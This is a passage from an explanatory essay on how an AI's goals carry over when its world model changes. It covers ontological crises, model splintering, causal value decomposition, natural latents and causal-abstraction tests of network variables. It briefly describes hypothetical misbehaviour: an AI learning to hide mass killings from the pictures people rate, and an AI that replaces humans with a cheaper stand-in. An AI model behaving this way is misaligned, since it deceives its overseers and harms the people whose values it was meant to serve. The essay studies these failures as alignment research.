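In the example above, this guarantees a gain of 0.8, which is exactly what the policy achieves. In their experiments, the method also had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

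Both theorems concern wrong rewards and assume we know how often the agent visits each state in the real environment. An agent that trains inside a learned model can measure these frequencies only in the model, where they may be wrong too. Staying close to known behaviour can also rule out most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task, the penalised agent gained 1.09 over the base policy, while an agent trained on the true reward gained 9.61.

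## What happens to a value when the model it was written on is replaced?

Retraining a world model can remove the errors that an agent exploits, but it can also remove the states that the agent's goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the agent's next model may not contain them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats such crises as part of the wider problem that an agent needs models at several levels of detail, and these do not match perfectly.

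A goal written on sensor readings would still apply after the model is replaced, because the agent keeps the same sensors. De Blanc rejects this approach because the agent may manipulate those readings. Hibbard would have the agent match the goal's description to the new model. De Blanc instead uses the structure of the old and new models to calculate a translation between them.

### Translating a goal with two maps

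De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ has one column per current state, which lists the probability of each next state. Each column of a second matrix, A, lists the probability of each observation in that state. The old model's matrices are T₀ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ and A₁. Both models have the same actions and observations, because these belong to the agent's body.

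The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It plays the same role as an abstraction map, so if U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ. The map may be random, with a new state corresponding to several old states with different probabilities. The new state's utility is then the probability-weighted average of theirs. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the two models have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly a one-to-one match.

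To find φ, he also looks for a map ψ in the other direction (he writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse). Together, the maps should let each model simulate the other, as in a bisimulation. To predict the effect of action x on a state in the new model, we translate the state with φ, apply T₀ˣ and translate the result back with ψ. The prediction should be close to what T₁ˣ gives. The old model should also predict nearly the same observations as the new one, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same requirements apply with the models swapped.

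De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution P and an approximation Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i))

It is 0 only if Q equals P, and it is infinite if Q rules out something that can happen. When P is certain of one outcome, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that Q gives to that outcome, which is 0.69 for a probability of ½ and 2.3 for a probability of 1/10. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

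Σ_x [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal explanation because the matrices in his printed formula have incompatible sizes. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this divergence ignores how similar two states are. If the true next state is certain but the prediction gives it less than full probability, the divergence is the same whether the rest goes to a neighbouring state or to one at the far end of the model.

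### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

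A simple search, which started from random maps and improved them step by step, found several different local optima. The table shows the best φ from ten runs. Each column gives the probabilities with which a new cell corresponds to the old ones:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
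| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Translated utility** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the old corridor correspond to the ends of the longer one, and the extra cell in the middle is an almost even mixture of the two old inner cells. The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc finds this the most natural answer, though he allows that one could make a weaker case for the fourth cell.

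He also observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old cells, which return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but much less for the new middle cell, which does so only 28% of the time. Translation also makes predictions less accurate. If the agent moves right from the new second cell, it reaches the third, but the translated old model gives this a probability of only 28% and puts 72% on the fourth. The goal survives because it depends only on the right end, which the agent can see.

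Other goals would transfer less well. Suppose the agent had been told to stay in the left half of the corridor, so that the first two old cells were worth 1 and the others 0. The middle cell of the new corridor would then be worth 0.503. That value comes from the corridor's symmetry, not from anyone's decision that the middle deserves half credit.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the models use different time steps, and when states are continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since agents meant to serve human values may need to do the same.

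### Values that leave no trace

Another limit would remain even with a faster algorithm. Suppose a sealed capsule contains a seed that is either alive or dead. The seed never changes, and nothing the agent does or sees will ever depend on it. The old model has one state for each case, worth 1 if the seed is alive and 0 if it is dead. The new model also has two states, with the same structure.

One map matches "alive" with "alive", and another matches "alive" with "dead", which reverses the goal. Both have a total divergence of 0, so they are equally perfect by de Blanc's criterion, and the search will find one or the other depending on where it starts. The names of the states would identify the right map, but the method is not allowed to use them. When two states are interchangeable in this way, comparing dynamics and observations cannot show which one people valued.

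*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* avoids translation by ruling such values out. It defines rewards on "instrumental states", each of which is a complete list of the probabilities of what the agent would observe after any course of action. Every model that predicts observations gives these probabilities, so the reward is defined in all of them. The main requirement is that the reward of a mixture of two states is the average of their rewards. The paper proves that for every such reward there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which it began.

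The agent doesn't have to run the experiment at every step or see the results of its actions. Someone who donates to fight malaria may never learn whom the money saved, but it is possible to find out. There is no such test for the seed in the capsule. A robot can check a vase by looking at it, but the designer still has to specify that experiment.

### When a concept comes apart

A new model can also keep an old concept but give it several possible meanings. The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this "model splintering". *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, uses the definition of death as an example. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together, so doctors could define death by the heart. Medicine then made it possible for one to happen without the others. A police AI with the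 old definition would arrest heart surgeons for the "deaths" that happen during transplants.

Value splintering occurs when a goal depends on a concept that has splintered. Several versions of the goal then match on every past case but differ on new ones. Concept extrapolation is Armstrong's name for extending the concept to the new cases while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he points out that some concepts have one natural successor and others have several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to the quantity physicists define from energy and entropy and to the scientific study of how warm people feel. An agent like de Blanc's would have to know which successor its designer wanted.

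Armstrong has also proposed a general way to describe a change of model. In *“Generalised” models*, he represents a model by three things: a set of features, a set of environments (combinations of feature values) and a probability distribution Q. A relation r between two models records which environments in one correspond to which in the other. For a set E₀ of old environments, r(E₀) is the set of new ones related to any member of E₀, and r⁻¹ works in the opposite direction. The relation counts as a proper map between the models if, for all sets E₀ and E₁,

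Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) and Q₁(E₁) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(E₁))

*Generalised models as a category* explains these conditions as probability flowing along the connections. The environments related to E₀ must receive all of its probability and may receive more from elsewhere. A many-to-one relation is a coarse-graining, and a one-to-many relation is a refinement. Armstrong thinks that most changes of model are a refinement followed by an improvement in the probabilities, but he lists the framework's treatment of improvements as one of its weaknesses. He told AXRP that he wasn't sure the framework was useful except as an aid to thinking.

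### The robot learns about the vase

The cleaning robot's original model did not include the vase. Suppose the robot now learns a better model that splits "clean" into two outcomes, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. The new model correctly predicts that fast cleaning breaks the vase half the time.

If the robot's sensors report only whether the room is clean, de Blanc's method maps both clean outcomes to the old state "clean", so both get a translated utility of 1. Fast cleaning still scores 1.0 and careful cleaning 0.8, so the robot still cleans fast, even though it can now foresee the broken vase.

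Even the best ψ, which translates "clean" into an intact vase with probability 0.72 and a broken one with probability 0.28, leaves a total divergence of 0.37. This shows that the old model lacked something, but the divergence would be the same if fast cleaning left a harmless streak on the wall half the time instead of breaking the vase. The relation still satisfies Armstrong's conditions for a valid refinement under both plans, because the old probability of "clean" equals the sum of the probabilities of the two new outcomes. Under fast cleaning, 1 = 0.5 + 0.5, and under careful cleaning, 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.

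Neither measure of fidelity includes the intended value, so neither can show that the translation is wrong. In terms of the two-condition test for transfer, the designer's value was constant across the old block "clean", but the intended value varied within it.

The robot could instead treat the old utility as evidence about what people want. The designer gave "clean" a value of 1 without considering broken vases, and at least three readings fit that:

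| What the designer may have meant | Careful cleaning | Fast cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean room counts | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Only a clean room with an intact vase counts | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Only a clean room with a broken vase counts | 0 | 0.5 |

The robot could ask someone which reading is right, and one answer would be enough. Knowing which questions to ask is harder, because a detailed model splits "clean" in thousands of ways. Armstrong's work on image classification suggests a partial solution. In one task, a picture shows two zeros or two ones, stacked vertically, and a program has to label it "zero" or "one". It could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or any small part of either. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the two digits can differ, so the program has a reason to ask which one matters. In the same way, runs in which the room is clean and the vase is broken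 would show the robot that a room can be clean even when the vase is broken. But the colour of the walls can also vary independently of cleanliness, and Armstrong acknowledges that humans have to judge which features matter.

His other option is to combine several readings cautiously, so that doing very badly on one outweighs doing well on another. For example, the robot could add the logarithms of its scores. With the first two readings, careful cleaning gets ln 0.8 + ln 0.8 = −0.45 and fast cleaning gets ln 1 + ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the robot cleans carefully. If fast cleaning broke the vase only once in a million runs, the robot would choose it instead. Combining readings this way is less extreme than planning by the lower bound of a block.

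But adding the third reading would make the robot switch to cleaning fast, because careful cleaning scores 0 on that reading and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised a similar objection. He imagined someone who wants a high bank balance, and two ways to extend that goal. In one they always want a high balance, and in the other they want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. The two extensions agree up to that point and are exact opposites afterwards, so no compromise between them is possible.

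Armstrong replied that the combination was "more a placeholder than a full method" and didn't really work for opposed values. He would ignore a reversal unless people's behaviour suggested it. This would exclude the third reading, since people show no sign of wanting their vases broken. The reply is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of people that comparing the two models does not provide.

### Which parts of a value need revising

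Asking people to reconsider their whole utility function every time a model changes would be impractical. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule for finding the parts that need attention. It applies to causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The value of x given y is the amount that x adds once y is already in place:

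u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

Under this condition, once we fix a variable's direct effects, its value does not depend on any other variable except possibly its causes. In Vassend's main example, an antibiotic affects whether a patient's symptoms improve and whether the patient has an adverse reaction. Both results affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare. A risk factor also makes a reaction more likely. Once we know whether the patient improved and whether they had a reaction, the value of having given the antibiotic does not depend on the risk factor.

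Under this condition, the total utility is a sum with one term per variable, each depending only on that variable and its direct effects:

u(total) = u(welfare) + u(stay | welfare) + u(relief | stay, welfare) + u(reaction | stay, welfare) + u(antibiotic | relief, reaction)

When the graph changes, a term needs revising only if its variable gains or loses a direct effect. If an intervention fixes a variable's value, the variable's former causes no longer affect it, so only the terms for those causes may need revising. If the graph left out a shared effect of several variables, we need a new term for that effect and revised terms for its direct causes. The amount of work depends on how many variables the change involves, not on the size of the graph.

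Vassend illustrates this with numbers. High welfare is worth 100, a long stay −10, relief 10 and a reaction −30. Giving the antibiotic adds 5 if the patient gets relief without a reaction. The total for a patient with high welfare, a short stay, relief and no reaction is therefore 100 + 0 + 10 + 0 + 5 = 115. Now suppose a second drug prevents the reaction. The antibiotic no longer affects whether a reaction occurs, so its term depends only on relief, and Vassend sets the new value at 2. The terms for welfare, stay and relief carry over, which gives 112. The condition identifies the antibiotic's term as the one to reconsider but doesn't determine its new value, which someone still has to supply.

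Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions. The first is that once a variable's direct effects are fixed, its more distant effects do not change the value it adds. The second is that an intervention leaves values unchanged wherever it leaves the graph unchanged. The third is that the value of an intervention depends only on what it causes. The graph must also be "value sufficient", meaning that it includes every effect that any two of its variables share. Vassend assumes a single known graph without cycles and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

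For the cleaning robot, the old graph has one arrow, from the cleaning method to whether the room is clean. The new graph adds an arrow from the method to whether the vase stays intact. Under the rule, people need to say what an intact vase is worth and reconsider the value of the method, while the term for a clean room carries over.

However, this doesn't fit what people want in the example. If they care only about results, the method's own term is 0 and the total is u(clean) + u(vase), so a clean room adds the same amount whether or not the vase is broken. But if people value a clean room with an intact vase at 1 and every other combination at 0, a clean room adds 1 only if the vase is intact, which no sum of two separate terms can produce.

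In Vassend's framework, the mismatch would be a sign that the graph lacks a shared effect, such as whether the owner is pleased with the room. With that variable in the graph, pleasing the owner can be worth 1 and all the other terms can be 0, so the term for a clean room has to change from 1 to 0 after all. The rule can identify the right terms to revise only once the graph is right. It also assumes that the old variables still exist in the new model, so it would not help an agent whose new model no longer contained atoms.

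*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that revise their causal beliefs but never need to translate their values. Utility is one of the variables in the agents' causal models, and the paper suggests that an agent can usually observe it. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. When the number of snakes rises, the governor learns that the policy was a mistake, but his goal stays the same. A cleaning robot that received a score from its owner after each run could likewise learn that broken vases lower its score.

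Even then, the robot might never correct its behaviour. Halpern and colleagues show that an agent can settle into a steady state in which the action that seems best under its false beliefs produces only evidence that agrees with them. Suppose the robot believes that the vase breaks half the time however it cleans. It then expects a score of 0.5 from fast cleaning and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from careful cleaning, so it always cleans fast. Fast cleaning does break the vase half the time, so the robot never finds out that careful cleaning would have scored 0.8.

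## Do the model's variables mean what people meant?

An agent that replaces its world model starts with a goal defined in the old model, which it has to translate, but human values aren't defined in any machine's model. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as friends, vases and happiness, and an AI may divide the world up differently. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) asks what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the things in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means.

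### Values about things nobody observes

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as a person's mood. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables. People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. They also care about strangers whose lives their choices will never affect, so their behaviour cannot reveal how much they care. Some latent variables correspond to nothing real. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do about that if there are no ghosts.

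Suppose an AI tries to learn people's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if the news in it shows mass graves, but they miss killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may then learn to keep mass killings out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they would have to predict the results. They may even lack the concepts they need, as someone who lived before modern biology would if asked about genetic engineering.

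An AI that plans with a person's model inherits that model's mistakes, but if it uses its own model, the things the person values may not be defined in it. Wentworth thinks the problem is solvable for some concepts. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one, so even an alien would find the concept useful.

### Equal predictions, different variables

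It might seem enough to check that the AI predicts the same observations as people do. But models with different latent variables can make identical predictions. Suppose a robot sees its owner every morning and every evening. The owner smiles on half of these occasions, and the morning and evening match on 80% of days. Three models fit this perfectly, each with a mood that is good on half of all days:

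| Model | Chance that the morning smile matches the mood | Chance that the evening smile matches the mood |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 100% |
| C | 88.7% | 88.7% |

All three models predict two smiles on 40% of days, none on 40%, and one on 20%, so we can't tell them apart from a record of smiles, however long. But the moods in A and B differ on one day in five, so "keep the owner in a good mood" is a different goal in each.

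### When a translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's. Call the agents Alice and Bob, and their latent variables Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Both agents predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be readings from different places or times. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
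- **Mediation:** once we know an agent's latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). The latent variable explains everything that connects the two observations.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Alice's latent variable, so Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Suppose the agents agree on the observables and both of their latent variables mediate. Then, by the theorem, Λᴬ is a function of every mediating Λᴮ Bob could use if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

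Wentworth and Lorell prove that the conditions are sufficient by manipulating diagrams, but for variables with countably many values a short calculation is enough. Fix a value of Λᴮ, and let q be the probability that f₁(X₁) equals some value v. Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree, f₂(X₂) also equals v with probability q, and the probability that both equal v is q. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴮ, so the probability that both equal v is also q². Therefore q = q², so q is 0 or 1, and Λᴮ determines Λᴬ.

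Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. Either one mediates, since once we know its value, it cannot vary with the other. If Λᴬ is a function of whatever latent variable Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The mood in model A does not meet this condition, because the evening smile does not determine it.

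In a gas that has settled to a uniform temperature, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives almost exactly the same temperature. Once we know that temperature, learning the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion adds practically nothing to what we know about the other. Any agent that can explain why the two portions are related must have variables that determine the temperature, even if its physics looks nothing like ours.

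### The approximate theorem

Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. It measures uncertainty by entropy, written H, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a known result has an entropy of 0. Suppose either observation alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λᴬ. Suppose also that Bob's model falls short of perfect mediation by at most ε_med bits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc used to compare models. Then

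H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities usually agree. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of ½. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0, and the theorem limits the uncertainty about the majority given the bias to about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

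In this example the majority is redundant, but it does not mediate. Heads are the majority in a batch with 510 heads and in one with 900, but we would expect more heads in the other batch after seeing 900. The majority still translates, because the first half of the proof only needs Alice's variable to be redundant and Bob's to mediate. A concept can therefore translate without explaining everything that connects the observations.

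### From a broken vase to a private experience

A broken vase leaves shards on the floor, a gap on the shelf and a crash on any sound recording. Suppose the vase breaks half the time and each trace is misleading 1% of the time, independently of the others. Someone who has seen nothing then has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the vase broke, and someone who has seen one trace has 0.08 bits. If Bob's variables mediate between two such traces, knowing those variables leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty.

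If each trace misleads 10% of the time, the bound is 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless. Grouping six such traces into two observations of three traces each lowers the bound to 0.28 bits. "Broken vase" is therefore a plausible natural latent if enough independent traces survive.

The owner's mood in model C does worse. One smile leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the mood, so the bound is 1.02 bits, which is more than the initial uncertainty. A mood that also affects the owner's voice, sleep and appetite would do better. A moment of unease that the owner hides and soon forgets may leave hardly any traces, but the owner would still prefer to avoid it.

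The theorem does not show that people's values depend only on natural latents. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short overview of the subject, notes that people tend to share concepts such as "cat" and "pain" but often disagree about how "freedom" applies to a situation. If two people apply "freedom" differently, an AI cannot match both. The theorem also requires the agents to make the same predictions about the chosen observations, but an AI that is much better than people at interpreting a recording would make different predictions.

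The theorem also puts no limit on how complicated the translation is. Bob's latent variable might be an entire video of the room. Whether the vase broke is a function of that video, but computing the function requires recognising a broken vase in the footage, and having Bob's variable makes that no easier. Even with a perfect translation of "broken vase", an agent may still clean fast, because having the concept does not give it a reason to avoid breaking vases.

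*The Plan*, a 2025 update on Wentworth's research, describes natural latents as a major foothold on the problem, though his main focus has since shifted. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes this work for having too few worked examples and connecting the mathematics to them too loosely. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a different approach that also starts from agreement on a few given variables. It is meant to show that agents will then share more abstract ones, as *Condensation and Relevance* explains. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) relies on variety in the data instead. It proves that hidden concepts can be identified if the classes of data differ enough, without assuming what type of concept to look for.

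### Will capable AIs share human concepts?

The optimistic answer is that the structure of the world makes some concepts natural, so any good predictor will find them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers have also found interpretable structure in neural networks, and different networks seem to learn similar internal representations.

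If this continues, reading an AI's world model may be enough, even if its plans and goals remain opaque. Engineers could find the model's variable for "vase intact" and use it to define a goal. They could also discard the rest of the agent and train a new planner on the extracted model. Supporters expect such a model to be readable because many parts of the agent have to use it, which favours storing concepts in a consistent format. The evidence from current language models is mixed. When researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as there, but it did not mention the tower when asked about Rome.

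Wentworth describes the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He understands Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, to believe that powerful AIs will mostly think in concepts alien to ours. On this view, a faithful translation of "human" might exist but be extremely long in the AI's terms, so instilling it would take more precision than engineers have. The AI would then care about its own version of "humans" and might replace us with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Wentworth considers near-certain doom a reasonable forecast if this view is right, and he gives the view a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

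Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expects larger differences between human and AI concepts when the concepts depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, "easy to understand" depends on what takes a mind effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. He thinks human values also depend heavily on the thinker's workings.

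Others in the discussion answered that people are part of the environment too. An AI that predicts people well will probably represent what they want, and even what they would come to want after more thought, because this helps explain what they say and do. One critic doubted that there is a coherent answer to what people want, since what they pursue often differs from what they claim to value.

The point about prediction seems strong for values that people often express in their behaviour. "What the owner finds appealing" may be reflective for the owner, but for the robot it is a fact that affects many of the owner's choices. The argument is weaker for anything that people rarely express. Its supporters also accept that an AI's representation of human values may differ from the AI's own values.

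Yudkowsky suspected that the larger disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably give an AI any intended goal, even when a short translation exists. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. One of his hopes is to find the part of an AI that searches for plans and change what it searches for.

### Testing a variable by swapping its contents

Experiments can partly settle whether a network has a variable for something. In the simplest test, researchers train a small program to detect whether a vase is broken from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it runs. But a network may carry information that it never uses, so causal abstraction tests what a variable does by changing it.

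The idea is to compare the network with a simple algorithm that it might be implementing. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L_i is the network after an intervention i, such as fixing some of its activations. The map τ translates the network's states into states of the algorithm H, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on H. Running the network under i and then translating the result with τ must give the same result as running H under ω(i). Completeness for a Galois connection has the same form, with an ordinary step in place of an intervention.

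One example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second does, and checks whether they are equal. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In another run, the first pair doesn't match. If we copy B₁ from that run into the original one, B₁ and B₂ are both false and the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". To test a network, we run it on both inputs, copy the activations that supposedly hold B₁ from the second run into the original one, and check whether its answer also becomes "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

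Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to the activations before the swap and reverse it afterwards. On the task with pairs, researchers found no group of neurons in a trained network that played the role of B₁, but they found one after rotating the space of activations.

A test of the cleaning robot could use two runs, one with a clean room and an intact vase and another with a dirty room and a broken vase. If testers copy only the value of "vase broken" from the second run into the first, the robot should plan to sweep up glass but not to wash the floor.

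### When almost any match succeeds

The result of this test depends on which alignment maps we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if every invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
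- Every layer has activations that can lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

These are weak assumptions for a language model. Its activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can in effect look up both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce activations that make the network give that answer. When the map itself runs the algorithm in this way, the test gives no evidence about how the network normally operates.

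Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The task is to predict the recipient. With a flexible map, the swaps gave the right result 100% of the time even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. During the training of one model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps, which include rotations, followed the model's ability more closely.

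The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. In the task with pairs, the maps stayed at about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects. The map for the language models also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system runs any program. They are willing to say that such a network implements the algorithm, because the map gives control over the network's behaviour. But they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations should also be able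 to solve it with arrows. A variable that keeps its role on new kinds of input is more likely to be one the network really uses.

That is a good standard, and the failure on new names shows it can expose a bad map. But for safety, the new cases that matter most may be ones nobody has thought to test.

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. If the model has a variable for carrying the one, replacing "carry" with "don't carry" in 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. They found a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, for which such swaps produced the predicted answer with high accuracy. But the map combined two unrelated directions in the space of activations, at right angles to each other. One separated sums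 with a carry from sums without, and the other changed the answer by ten. Removing both reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so its addition hardly seemed to depend on them, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. In a comparison case where the variable was genuine, the direction that separated the inputs lined up with the one that changed the output.

The same mistake could make a cleaning robot look careful. Suppose its network detects broken glass but its planner never uses this information, and a separate direction in its activations makes the robot stop. If a map joined the two into one variable, an engineer could copy "vase broken" into a run with an intact vase, and the robot would stop as if it had been trained to protect vases. The engineer could catch the error by breaking a real vase and checking whether the robot keeps cleaning.
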